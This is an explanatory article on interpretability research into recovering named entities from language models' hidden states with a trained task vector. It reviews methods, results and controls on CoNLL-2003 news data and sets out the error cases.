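# Recovering the named entity a language model represents by decoding its hidden states into text

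## Entities, their names and the hidden states of a language model

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. It turns the text into vectors (long lists of numbers) and transforms them in many steps. When the text contains a name such as "Eiffel tower", some of the vectors presumably carry information about the tower, since the model can go on to write that it stands in Paris. People can't see this information by looking at the numbers, so researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have tried to turn such vectors back into the names they stand for. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) defines this as a separate task called entity mention reconstruction, in which a model receives one of its own vectors and has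 to write out the name.

### From text to vectors and back

Language models operate on tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into these tokens. The vocabulary holds single characters, fragments of words and many whole words, so tokens can spell any text, usually in several ways. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) gives the example of "sampler", which a tokeniser might always cut into "sam" and "pler", although "s", "ample" and "r" would also spell it. Most of the models that Morand and colleagues studied have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens.

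Every token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector that the model learned in training and looks up whenever the token occurs. This vector contains 768 numbers in the smallest model that Morand and colleagues used, which is from the Pythia family of open research models, and 2,560 in Microsoft's Phi-2. Within a model, the vector length stays the same from the embedding to the last layer.

The layers then change the vectors. Write h(t, ℓ) for the vector at token t after layer ℓ, so that h(t, 0) is the embedding. In the standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds two things to the vector it receives, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*:

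h(t, ℓ) = h(t, ℓ−1) + a(t, ℓ) + m(t, ℓ)

The term a(t, ℓ) is the output of the layer's attention component, and m(t, ℓ) is the output of its multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. The formula leaves out some rescaling. The vector h(t, ℓ) is a hidden state, which much of the literature calls an activation or a representation.

Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so at any depth the hidden state is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Information that one layer adds remains in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. A single hidden state can therefore hold the identity of the current token, information about the surrounding sentence, and information for predicting the next word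 all at once, which complicates any question about what its content is.

Information moves from one token to another only through attention. Each layer has multiple attention heads that work in parallel. For the token at position t, a head computes a query vector from the hidden state there and compares it with a key vector from each available position. Positions whose keys match the query better receive larger weights. The head also computes a value vector from each of these positions. It takes the weighted sum of the value vectors, transforms the result and adds it to the residual stream at t.

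The models discussed here process text from left to right, so the hidden states at position t depend only on the tokens up to and including t. The hidden states at "Eif", the first piece of "Eiffel tower", are therefore the same whatever comes next. Within a name, only the hidden states at the last token can reflect the whole name, so researchers who want a vector for an entity usually take a hidden state from that token, called the last-token state.

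After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state by its output matrix, also called the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so the multiplication yields one score s per token. A function called softmax converts the scores to probabilities:

p(i) = exp(s(i)) / Σⱼ exp(s(j))

To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again. Each run outputs only a probability distribution over the next token. After "The Eiffel tower", the most likely next token might be "is" or "in". The model does not normally output a statement of which entity the text has just mentioned.

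### Entity, mention and hidden state

An entity is a particular person, place, organisation or other thing that has a name. A mention is a stretch of text that refers to an entity. Linguists and engineers distinguished the two long before large language models, because an entity can have several names, some of which it shares with other entities. "NYC" and "New York City" are two mentions of one entity. "Bush" in an American newspaper may refer to either of two presidents, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that "Washington" can be a state, a city or a man. Entity linking is the task of matching a mention to the right entry in a list of entities, most often a Wikipedia page.

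Not every mention of an entity is a name. In a passage about a finance executive called Victoria Chen, Jurafsky and Martin count "her" and "the 38-year-old" as mentions of Chen alongside her full name. Such mentions are interesting for decoding because a hidden state at "her" could carry information about Chen even though no part of her name appears there.

A hidden state belongs to one token in one text after one layer, so it is distinct from both the entity and the mention. Phi-2 has 32 layers, so one occurrence of a three-token name has 96 hidden states and three embeddings. An occurrence in a different sentence has a different set. People who speak of "the model's representation of the Eiffel Tower" have either picked one of these vectors or combined several, and the choice can affect what they find.

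The token "Bush" has the same embedding in a 1990 article about George H. W. Bush as in a 2004 article about his son, George W. Bush. If the hidden states in later layers distinguish the two men, attention must have brought in the difference from earlier words in the article. "NYC" and "New York City" consist of different tokens and start from unrelated embeddings, so any common content that marks them as the same city has to come from the layers. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given model separates the two presidents or links the two names for the city.

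### Names that take several tokens

If every entity had its own token, reading out a name might only require finding the right row in a table. A few entities come close, such as "France", which is a single token in the models that Morand and colleagues examined. But "Eiffel tower" is split into "Eif", "fel" and " tower", and no item in the vocabulary stands for the whole. The name of the mathematician Mandelbrot is split into "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t", so the last-token state, which is supposed to represent Mandelbrot, is at the letter "t".

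Names usually span more than one token. Morand and colleagues took their test data from CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text in which annotators had marked the names. With the Pythia tokeniser, 87% of the mentions in the test set have two or more tokens. The median is three, and some mentions have eight to twelve.

A readout that can return only single tokens cannot give the full name of an entity when that name spans several tokens. Barez and colleagues illustrate the problem with "photoperiodism", which a tokeniser may cut into several pieces. If the readout shows "photo", the reader cannot tell whether the vector concerns photoperiodism or another word that begins the same way. Similarly, "Tower" alone would not identify the Eiffel Tower. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same restriction in the main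 form of their readout and note that many important concepts take more than one token.

One cannot simply extend the table either. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion (50,000³) three-token sequences. Hardly any of them are names, but no list of those names would stay complete, because people keep naming things.

There is good evidence that models join the pieces of a word into something like a unit. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took English words that have their own token, forced each into two pieces, and ran Llama 2-7B on both versions. They then compared the vectors near the top of the network at the intact word and at the last piece of the split one. "Poor", split into "po" and "or", reached a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the intact word (1 would mean that the vectors point in the same direction), while "error", split into "err" and "or",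 reached only 0.48. So the joining can fail, and when it does, this affects the model's predictions. When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", the likely continuations included "technology". When it was split into "advance" and "d", they included "raft" and "iet", as though the final "d" had begun a new word, "draft" or "diet".

To find out where a model joins the pieces of a word, Busigin and Pinter copied intermediate vectors from runs that had succeeded into runs that had failed. They used thousands of pairs like "poor" and "error", which share their last piece. Copying the attention output of the second layer closed 53% of the gap in similarity to the successful word. In pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output did almost nothing (1%), while copying the MLP output of the same layer closed 53%. Attention therefore brings information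 about the earlier piece to the last position, and the MLP combines it with what is already there. Attention and the MLP played these same roles in twelve models, within roughly the first third of the layers at most, and for words of up to six pieces.

This supports the habit of looking for an entity at the last token of its name, but it is not direct evidence about names. Busigin and Pinter left out every word that has no single-token form, because they would have had no intact version to compare it with. "Eiffel tower" has no single-token form either, and so no reference vector. A researcher who suspects that the state at " tower" represents the whole name therefore needs another test.

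### What counts as an answer

Given one hidden state from a known token and layer, which entity does it represent, if any, and how could anyone check the answer?

Morand and colleagues start with cases where the correct answer appears in the text. They take a hidden state from a mention that annotators have marked, decode it into a string, and count a success only if the string equals the original mention. A computer can apply this standard, called exact match, to thousands of cases without anyone's judgement. However, it compares mentions, although the question is which entity the model represents.

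A decoder can identify the right entity but give it a different name from the one in the text. If the text has "NYC" and the decoder produces "New York City", exact match counts this as a failure, so Morand and colleagues describe their scores for decoding from the vector alone as a lower bound. One of their actual failures is "Rangoon", which was decoded as "Yangon", the newer name of the same city. Looser string matching would not solve the problem, because similar names can refer to different entities. "Alba Berlin", a basketball club, was decoded as "Berlin", a city whose name shares most of its letters with the club's.

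The opposite error is harder to notice. Suppose the decoder returns "Bush" for a hidden state from the 1990 article and for one from 2004. Both count as exact matches, but neither shows that the hidden states distinguish the two men. Showing that would require decoding more than the name, or linking the decoded string to an entry in a list of entities, which brings back the ambiguity that entity linking is meant to resolve.

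The check also works only when the text names the entity. Decoders are more interesting to use on hidden states at words like "her", or wherever an entity may affect the model's processing without appearing in the text. In those cases, the researcher has to rely on the decoder's results for named entities or find independent evidence. Even a correct name shows only that the information was recoverable from the vector, and the later layers might not use it.

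Existing methods interpret a hidden state in three ways. The first projects it onto the vocabulary to get a ranking of single tokens, as in the logit lens that nostalgebraist (2020) proposed in the blog post *interpreting GPT*. The second uses a probe, a small model trained to predict a property that researchers chose beforehand, such as whether the entity is a person or a place. The third gives the hidden state to a language model and has it generate text, which can be as long as the name requires. Morand and colleagues use the third method, with one learned input vector that prompts the model for the mention.

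## How a hidden state is turned back into a name

Morand and colleagues decode a hidden state by running the same model twice. In the first run, the model reads a sentence and they save one hidden state. In the second, they feed it back in as though it were a word, followed by a learned vector that prompts the model to write a name. The model's weights do not change.

### The procedure step by step

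Take a sentence that begins "The Eiffel tower has been", and Phi-2 as the model.

1. The tokeniser cuts the name into "Eif", "fel" and " tower", and the model processes the sentence as usual.
2. The researchers save the last-token state, the vector at " tower", after a layer ℓ of their choice, say layer 15. Call this vector z.
3. They start a new run. The model would normally look up an embedding for each input token, but they skip this step and supply two vectors directly: z in the first position and the task vector θ in the second.
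4. Both vectors pass through all 32 layers. At the second position the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the decoding works, "Eif" comes out on top.
5. The program appends "Eif" to the input, with its ordinary embedding, and runs the model again. The next token should be "fel", and the one after that " tower".
6. The model should then output an end-of-text marker, at which point generation stops. The researchers compare the resulting string with the mention in the sentence.

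The order of the inputs and the end marker follow Morand and colleagues' diagram of their method. The second run receives only z from the original sentence, so the model has to produce "Eif" and "fel" from a vector it computed at " tower".

The order matters because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The model therefore processes z in the first position exactly as it would without the task vector. The task vector can influence what the second position takes from z, but it cannot first convert z into a form that is easier for the model to use.

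The procedure returns one name per hidden state, whereas the logit lens returns a ranking of tokens. Morand and colleagues suggest that beam search, which follows several partial outputs in parallel, could produce a ranking of names.

### Training the task vector

The task vector is the only thing that Morand and colleagues train. For each layer ℓ, they look for the vector that makes the correct mentions as probable as possible:

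θ(ℓ) = argmax over θ of Σ Σₖ log p(mₖ | z, θ, m₁, …, mₖ₋₁)

The first sum runs over all mentions in the training data, each with its own z from layer ℓ, and the second runs over each mention's tokens, m₁, m₂ and so on. Suppose the model gives the tokens of "Eiffel tower" probabilities of 0.5 for "Eif", then 0.9 for "fel" and 0.95 for " tower". The probability of the whole name is their product, about 0.43, and the name adds the logarithm of that, −0.85, to the sum. The model must also learn where to stop, so the end marker presumably counts as the last token of each mention.

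An optimisation program computes how a small change in each number of θ would affect this sum, then adjusts θ accordingly, while the model's own weights stay frozen. It repeats these steps over 15 passes through the training data, which come from CoNLL-2003 and contain 22,449 mentions of 7,820 different entities.

This method trains very few parameters. A task vector for Phi-2 has 2,560, about a millionth of the number of weights in the model. Even a full set, with one vector for the embeddings and one for each of the 32 layers, has fewer than 85,000.

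Fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's own weights, would probably have produced higher scores, but Morand and colleagues ruled it out because they wanted to interpret the model as it is. A fine-tuned model might have learned to recover names from hidden states during fine-tuning, so its success would be weaker evidence about the original model.

Morand and colleagues also decided against training a separate decoder. Their example of this approach is *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which tested how far ahead a single hidden state predicts the text. For instance, the model's next token after "Madison Square Garden is located in" is "New", and the test is whether the hidden state at "in" already contains "York". Pal and colleagues trained a separate linear model for each layer and each of the next four tokens. Morand and colleagues object that such decoders can't easily produce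 names of arbitrary length or retrieve a name from a text.

This criticism is fair for the linear models, but Pal and colleagues got their best results with another method, which closely resembles the task vector. They trained a prompt of ten vectors for each layer of a frozen model, GPT-J-6B, and put the hidden state into the run at the end of that prompt. The model then generated the continuation itself. This method outperformed both the linear models and four prompts in ordinary English, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". There is good reason to learn the prompt because, as Pal and colleagues point out, when a hand-written prompt fails, the information may still be in the hidden state but less prominent.

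The main novelty of entity mention reconstruction is that Morand and colleagues decode a name the model has just read, whereas Pal and colleagues decoded the tokens it was about to write. Morand and colleagues also use one vector instead of ten, and they insert the hidden state at the input instead of at the layer it came from.

### Prompt tuning and the name "task vector"

The training method is a form of prompt tuning, which Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) introduced in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* as an alternative to fine-tuning that trains far fewer parameters. An ordinary prompt consists of tokens, so its vectors must come from the model's table of embeddings. Prompt tuning instead puts freely adjustable vectors in front of the input and trains only these to make the correct output probable. On a collection of language-understanding tasks, it matched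 full fine-tuning in the largest model tested, which had 11 billion parameters.

Their default prompt had 100 vectors. When they cut it to one, performance dropped considerably in most of their models, and only the largest still did well. Morand and colleagues use a single vector in models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. This works possibly because repeating a name takes less instruction than judging whether one sentence follows from another.

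Morand and colleagues took the term "task vector" from Hendel, Geva and Globerson's *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), which used it for hidden states. Ilharco and colleagues had coined it for directions in a model's weight space. Hendel and colleagues obtained their vectors without training. They gave a model a few examples of a task, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", followed by an unrelated query, "Plum →", and saved the hidden state at the last arrow after an intermediate layer. They then patched it into a run on "Corn →" alone, overwriting the hidden state at the arrow. The model could now answer "Yellow" without having seen any examples. Over 18 simple tasks, this preserved 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples in the prompt.

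Hendel and colleagues also showed the model examples of one task while patching in the vector of another. For three such pairs of tasks, the model performed the patched task in 77% to 95% of cases. One vector can therefore determine which task a model performs, at least when the answer is a single token. How it does so is still poorly understood (*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, 2025).

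The task vectors of Hendel and colleagues arise in the model's normal operation, so they provide information about how the model represents a task. Morand and colleagues create their vectors by optimisation and place them at the input, where such vectors would not normally occur. They borrowed the name "task vector" because their vectors also have a function and do not stand for any word.

### Decoding without and with the source text

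Morand and colleagues train and test their task vectors in two settings. In the procedure above, which they call "uncontextual", the model receives only z and θ. For a correct answer, z must contain enough information to single out the name, and the model must have learned in training how to spell it. For Mandelbrot, z might contain most of the letters, or it might contain little more than "the mathematician known for fractals", with the weights supplying the rest. Exact match doesn't distinguish between these cases.

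In the "contextual" setting, the input also includes the sentence z came from, placed before the task vector. The model can now copy the name from the input, but it still has to find the right span. Morand and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Gaston Julia and Mandelbrot meet, the latter tells". If z comes from the final "t" of "Mandelbrot", the model must copy the second name rather than the first, starting three tokens before that "t", at "Mand", and stopping before "meet".

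With the sentence as context, z no longer has to contain the name and could just point to its place in the sentence. This explains why exact matches at layer 20 of Phi-2 reach 93%, compared with 64% without context. The higher figure shows that the model can locate and copy names, but it is weak evidence of how much of a name z holds. Because the task is to copy, alternative names are also no longer an issue, and if the sentence has "NYC", only "NYC" is correct.

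Language models seem to encode where names begin and end in their early layers. In *ToMMeR*, Morand, Tomeh and colleagues trained a detector with fewer than 300,000 parameters on these layers. It found 93% of the mentions across 13 collections of annotated text.

### Whether the task vector supplies the answer

Morand and colleagues found that a trained input vector could make the model write almost any name of reasonable length. They kept a task vector fixed, replaced z with random numbers, and optimised those numbers until the model wrote a particular name. If someone trained a new θ for every mention in the same way, the model would also write the correct names, but the result would be worthless as evidence about z.

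All mentions share the same θ, so θ can't explain why the model writes "Eiffel tower" for one hidden state and "Mandelbrot" for another. That difference must come from z. With θ alone, the model would give the same answer every time and could at best match the most frequent name in the test data. θ also has only 2,560 numbers, too few to hold a usable list of 7,820 names.

However, θ can still influence which kinds of answer the model favours. Lester and colleagues initialised their prompt vectors with the embeddings of the permitted answers, and those answers usually remained recognisable in the vectors after training. A task vector could hardly store thousands of names individually, but it could favour names over other words, and perhaps the sort of names that appear in the news. The output shows signs of this. When Morand and colleagues decoded the bare embedding of "The", they got "U.S.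 News & World Report", and the embedding of "of" gave "the United States of America". Neither embedding refers to an entity, but the task vector still prompts the model to produce a name.

As a control, Morand and colleagues replaced the prompt θ with a random vector, and the model wrote the correct name in 0% of cases in both settings. The prompt is therefore necessary, because a hidden state at the input is not enough to make the model write out a name. The control does not test whether θ contributes to the content of the name. A better test of that would be to keep θ, replace the hidden state z with that of an unrelated word, and measure how often a plausible name still appears.

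Testing each vector in the other setting is more revealing. The vector that Morand and colleagues trained with context at layer 20 of Phi-2 still achieves 41% when they remove the source text. The one they trained without context drops from 64% to 15% when they add the text, even though z is still there and the input now also contains the answer. Morand and colleagues conclude that the two settings have something in common, but θ seems to work as a prompt for inputs of one particular form. If it meant something like "write the name of this entity", extra information should not lower the score so much.

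### Whether the first layers can read a later hidden state

During the model's original training, its first layer received only token embeddings, but the procedure gives it a vector that has already passed through, say, 15 layers. Morand and colleagues therefore assume that hidden states are "layer-agnostic", meaning that the model works within a single representation space. They list this as an assumption in their limitations section, but elsewhere in the paper they treat it as demonstrated, and on their poster they give it as the first conclusion.

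The assumption probably holds to some extent because layers only add to the residual stream. The state at " tower" after layer 15 probably still contains part of the embedding of " tower", which the first layer can easily process. But that embedding alone can't explain the results. With Phi-2, decoding from the last token's embedding recovers 33% of names, about half of what the best middle layers achieve, so the early layers must be able to use some of what the later ones added.

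Because z comes before θ in the input, the frozen layers process z without a learned component to translate it. This is the paper's strongest evidence for some compatibility between layers.

Other research suggests that this compatibility has limits. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) describes experiments that skipped or reordered layers of existing models. The models still worked fairly well when the middle layers were changed, but skipping early layers was catastrophic. The paper concludes that the middle layers share a representation space that the first and last few layers do not share. If Phi-2 is similar, Morand and colleagues insert their vectors at a point where the vectors fit rather badly. The method still works, but it may miss names that z contains in a form the first layers can't use.

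Failures are hard to interpret when hidden states from different layers are all inserted at the model's input. If decoding works for a state from layer 15 but fails for one from layer 30, the model may have discarded the name by layer 30, or it may have stored it in a format that only the last layers can use. Pal and colleagues avoid this problem by inserting each hidden state at its own layer, but this leaves fewer layers to process states from late in the model. In a model with 32 layers, only two can process a state inserted at layer 30, while all 32 can process one inserted at the input.

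### What transfer between layers shows

If all layers encoded names the same way, one task vector should work for all of them. Morand and colleagues give one piece of evidence for a shared encoding and one against it.

The researchers first compared the task vectors they had trained for different layers of Phi-2 and found them "not particularly similar". This may understate the resemblance. The scale of their chart starts at a cosine similarity of 0.4 for the vectors trained without context, while the similarity between two random directions in 2,560 dimensions would typically be within a few hundredths of zero. But the vectors could resemble each other just because training started from similar values. Dissimilar vectors would not prove much either, since quite different prompts may do the same job. Comparing vectors trained for the same layer from different starting points would help in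 interpreting these similarities.

For more direct evidence, Morand and colleagues used the task vector from layer 20 to decode hidden states from other layers, for every token of the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark". They call applying the method to arbitrary tokens and layers the Entity Lens. The output is mostly sensible. At the token "Lights", for example, the layer-20 vector gives "City of Lights" at layers 6, 16, 21 and 26.

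Comparing this with the output of the vectors trained for each layer shows where the transfer is imperfect:

| Hidden state in Phi-2 | Task vector trained for that layer | Task vector from layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| "Lights", layer 6 | City of Lights | City of Lights |
| "Lights", layer 26 | Paris | City of Lights |
| "Lights", layer 32 | Paris | Paris Light |
| "of", layer 32 | City of | City of Edmonton |
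| "The", layer 32 | The | Oceania |

In each row the hidden state is the same and only the prompt differs. At layer 26 both answers are defensible, since "City of Lights" is a nickname of Paris. But the layer at which the model appears to connect the nickname with the city depends on the task vector. At layer 32 the layer-20 vector produces Edmonton and Oceania, which are unrelated to the phrase.

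In the example, the task vector from layer 20 can elicit names from hidden states as early as layer 6, so it doesn't depend on something peculiar to layer 20. This is useful in practice because Morand and colleagues would like to replace the many layer-specific vectors with one general vector.

Transfer is weaker evidence for a single representation space, in which the same direction would have the same meaning at every layer. It could succeed without such a space, because the second run sends z through the entire network, and 32 layers of processing might well turn two different encodings of a name into the same output. *No Free Swap* (2026) similarly argues that two layers can have very similar representations and yet compute different functions that happen to agree on typical inputs. The paper therefore proposes swapping the layers and measuring how much the model's output changes. The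 equivalent here would be to test every task vector on the hidden states of every layer, over the whole test set rather than one six-word phrase, and measure how fast exact match declines with the distance between the two layers.

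## How often the right name comes back

The best models Morand and colleagues tested can reproduce about 65% of names exactly as they appeared in the text from a single hidden state. The rate depends heavily on how common a name is, and many of the wrong answers are plausible names of other people.

### Data and models

The English part of CoNLL-2003 consists of Reuters news stories from 1996, with 946 articles for training, 216 for development and 231 for testing. According to the *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, annotators classed each name as a person, place, organisation or miscellaneous. Morand and colleagues ignored these classes and used only the position of each name. They have 22,449 training samples and 11,120 test samples, each of which is one mention in a text of about 26 tokens.

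The size of the test set is a little puzzling, because a histogram of name lengths in the same paper implies only about 5,000 test mentions, and *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition* (2017) gives 4,949 people, places and organisations for the official test split. Perhaps Morand and colleagues pooled the development and test splits. Pooling wouldn't affect the main results much, but it would matter slightly for the overlap between training and test names, discussed below.

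The experiment covered nine models. Six are Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They were trained on the same data under nearly the same conditions, so comparing them shows the effect of size. The other three are Microsoft's Phi-1.5, Phi-2 and Phi-3 mini, the last of which has just under 4 billion parameters.

All nine are small models from 2023 and 2024, far behind current ones. Morand and colleagues chose them partly to save computing power. More recent work on reading out multi-token concepts uses larger models. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), for example, uses five models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. The percentages in this section are therefore not reliable estimates for today's best models.

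### How much of a name one vector holds

Without context, Pythia-6.9B, Phi-2 and Phi-3 reach up to 65% exact match. Larger Pythia models do better, which Morand and colleagues attribute to their memorising more names. But size is not the only factor, since Phi-2 does about as well as Pythia-6.9B with less than half the parameters. The team repeated the Phi-2 experiment five times, and the results varied too little to be visible on their chart.

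At layer 20 of Phi-2, the model recovers 64% of names without context and 93% with it. So for at least 29% of the names, the hidden state is good enough to find the name in the sentence, but the model can't write the name from that state alone. Morand and colleagues conclude that models generally do not store a whole mention in its last-token state. Averaging the states of all the name's tokens improves the score, which also supports this conclusion.

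This conclusion probably holds for many names, but 29 points is somewhat too high. This is because the first layers may be unable to read some names that the vector holds, and exact-match scoring counts alternative names as wrong.

A single vector has enough room for a name, so lack of capacity can't explain the failures. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) optimised one input vector to make Llama-3.1-8B reproduce a text of up to 1,568 tokens. One vector was also enough for nearly 800 random tokens, while a typical name has three. However, *Progressive Cramming* (2026) attributes this capacity to how easily an optimised vector can steer the model's attention, rather than to a dense encoding of the text's meaning. These results therefore reveal little about what a hidden state contains when the model reads a sentence. Normally, later layers can use attention to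 retrieve a name's earlier tokens, so there is little need for its last token to encode the whole name.

Some evidence suggests that models discard information about the individual tokens in a name. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on hidden states from two Llama models to predict the current token and its neighbours. The probes were accurate in the early layers at most tokens, but their accuracy dropped sharply within those layers at the last token of a name. For example, the state at "Wars" in "Star Wars" soon gave little indication of "Star" or even "Wars".

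If Phi-2 does the same, its correct answers from the middle layers probably come from using the vector to identify the entity and spelling the name from what the model learned in training, rather than from copying stored tokens. This explanation is tentative, because a linear probe can miss information that a whole language model could use.

### Common names and long names

"Mandelbrot", which has four tokens, should be harder to recover than "France", which has one. Morand and colleagues separated the effect of length from that of familiarity by sorting the test names into a grid by number of tokens and number of occurrences in the Pile, a large public collection of text. The occurrences range from zero to about 90 million.

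Frequency mattered more than length. On their poster, Morand and colleagues report that the models reconstruct very frequent names exactly, however many tokens they have, and describe common names as "(almost) part of the vocabulary". Frequency and length are correlated because tokenisers tend to give common strings fewer tokens, but the grid can be used to compare names of the same length. Some cells contain few names, and they left out those with fewer than five.

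The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, so these counts closely approximate how often each string appeared in their training data. For the Phi models, which were trained on other texts, the counts are only a proxy. The counts also include every occurrence of a string, whichever entity it denotes. "Major" is very common, but mostly as an ordinary word, and only a small share of its occurrences refer to John Major, the British prime minister at the time of the news stories. Phi-2 failed to return "Major" exactly, as the examples below show.

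The frequency effect fits the idea that the model spells names from memory. If the vector held just a list of tokens, a rare name should be about as easy to read out as a common one of the same length. With context, the model can copy a name instead of recalling its spelling, and it does this well for rare names too. The results with context are the main support for the claim in the paper's abstract that models can represent entities "unseen during training".

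### Arbitrary sequences as a control

Morand and colleagues used Phi-2 to test whether a hidden state simply contains the last few tokens of any text, which would mean that recovering names is nothing special. They replaced the names with randomly chosen three-token sequences from the same data, requiring only that each sequence end at the end of a word. Both "Tower has been" and "fel tower has", which starts in the middle of a word, would qualify. The researchers then trained new task vectors for these sequences at every layer.

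| What Phi-2 has to write | Best exact match without context | Best exact match with context |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 65% | 93% |
| Arbitrary three-token sequences | 9% | 19% |

These results rule out the simple explanation that a hidden state generally contains the previous tokens in a form this method can recover. Morand and colleagues also infer that models have developed specific mechanisms for entities. That does not follow yet, because names differ from arbitrary sequences in other ways that could produce the same gap.

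Many of the names in CoNLL-2003 are countries and cities that occur very often in any large collection of text, while "fel tower has" must be rare. Some arbitrary sequences, such as "one of the", are also common, and Morand and colleagues do not report how often their control sequences occur in the Pile. But frequency strongly affects the results for names, so if most of the control sequences are much rarer than the names, that difference could explain part of the gap.

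The last token of a name also helps a model guess the tokens before it. After training on ordinary text, a model could guess that a name ending in "York" is "New York". Phi-2 recovers 33% of names from the last token's bare embedding, which contains no information about the preceding tokens. Only about 13% of the test names are single tokens (by the Pythia tokeniser, which should be similar to Phi-2's), so around 20 of the 33 percentage points must come from guessing the rest of a longer name. The earlier tokens of an arbitrary sequence are much harder to guess from a last token such as "been".

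The results with context are better evidence that names are special, because the model can copy the tokens instead of remembering or guessing them. Yet it still recovers only 19% of arbitrary sequences, even though it only has to find the token that the hidden state came from and copy it with the two before it. It probably fails because nothing in the text marks where an arbitrary sequence begins. For names, the model seems to compute the boundaries itself, and the ToMMeR detector of Morand and colleagues can read them from early layers.

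Morand and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism may extend to "other meaningful units", and two earlier studies suggest that it does. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) ran a very similar test on words that span several tokens. They took the last-token state of each word in Llama-2-7B, put it into a new prompt in place of a word, and asked the model in plain English to repeat that word twice. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the correct word in 64% of cases, without any trained vector. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's state produced the correct word.

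The match with Phi-2's 64% for names is a coincidence, because the models, texts and prompts all differ. Kaplan and colleagues do not mention removing names from their Wikipedia data, so some of their words may have been surnames. Still, the result makes it doubtful that the ability is limited to entities.

Feucht and colleagues found that the last tokens of ordinary multi-token words lose token information just as the last tokens of names do. They turned this loss into a score and used it to search texts for sequences that the model treats as units. For Llama-3-8B, the search returned phrases such as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding", as well as formatting commands. Only 3% to 5% of the sequences it found for that model were multi-token words or names.

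A better control would match each name with a frequent phrase that is not a name, such as "thank you for your understanding" or "interest rates". The phrase would have the same number of tokens as the name, a similar count in the Pile and a last token that is about equally informative. If the phrases were recovered as often as the names, the gap would be due to familiarity, or to being a unit of some kind. If names still did clearly better, the case for an entity-specific mechanism would be much stronger. For now, the evidence supports a mechanism for familiar or meaningful units, including names.

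### Names that occur in both training and test data

The training and test texts share many names. Taillé, Guigue and Gallinari (2020), in *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition*, checked the official splits of CoNLL-2003 and found that 52% of the mentions in the test set also occur in the training set, in the same form and with the same class. Another 20% share a word with a training name, and 28% are new. The proportions vary a lot by class:

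| Class | Same form in training | Shares a word | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 82% | 4% | 14% |
| Miscellaneous | 67% | 11% | 22% |
| Organisations | 54% | 17% | 29% |
| People | 14% | 43% | 43% |

*Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition* similarly reports that 50% of the test names are absent from training. Only 35% of the development names are absent, so the overlap with training would be larger if Morand and colleagues pooled the two splits.

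This much overlap is a less serious problem here than it would be for most machine-learning systems, because the task vector is too small to memorise the answers. The overlap also can't account for the whole score. Even if Phi-2 returned every test name that also occurs in the training set, it would score only 52% from those names, so at least 12 of its 64 percentage points must come from other names. With pooled splits, the minimum would be about 7 points.

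The task vector might still favour names that were frequent in its training data, such as countries. Morand and colleagues do not report separate scores for new names, which would show how large this effect is. A comparison between new and previously seen names would have to control for frequency in the Pile, because names that recur across news stories also tend to be the ones language models have learned best.

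### Exchanging the task vectors

When Morand and colleagues swapped Phi-2's layer-20 task vectors between the two settings, they also reported the character F-score, which gives partial credit for shared sequences of letters.

| Task vector | Without context: exact match / character F-score | With context: exact match / character F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without context | 64% / 61% | 15% / 30% |
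| Trained with context | 41% / 40% | 93% / 94% |
| Random | 0% / 13% | 0% / 17% |

The task vector that scored 41% was trained only to help the model find and copy names, yet it scores almost two thirds as high as the specialised vector when the sentence is missing. Much of the result therefore doesn't require training on recalling names from a hidden state, which suggests that the model already had the ability.

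Exact match is the better measure here. Averaged over the same answers, the character F-score should never be lower than exact match, because a perfect answer should score 100% and a wrong one can't score below zero. Yet it is lower in both of the trained vectors' results without context, possibly because some implementations penalise strings too short to contain the longest letter sequences they compare. A random vector also gets a character F-score of 13% to 17%, even though its answers are never correct.

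### What the wrong answers look like

Morand and colleagues list 20 randomly chosen failures of Phi-2 at layer 15, without context. They fall roughly into four groups:

| Type of error | Original name → decoded name |
|---|---|
| Same entity, different name | Rangoon → Yangon; Major → John Major |
| Scrambled or distorted spelling | IGLS → GLIS; Lahd → Hlad; WARSAW → WAWRZAWA; Patasse → Passeau |
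| Part of the name is correct | Guenther Huber → Peter Huber; M. Waugh → J. Waugh; David Boon → J. Boon; John Langmore → John Molyneaux; Alba Berlin → Berlin |
| Different name of a similar kind | Roberto Mancini → Carlo Mazzone; Ole Einar Bjorndalen → Bjorn Dæhlie; Pierre Van Hooydonk → Marc D'Haese; Kim Pan Keun → Lee Dong-kook; Wenchang → Changsha; Michael Cornwell → Mark Calwell; Berisha → Bushi; Gunn Margit Andreassen → Ingrid Bjørnson; Abel Balbo → Giuseppe Bologna |

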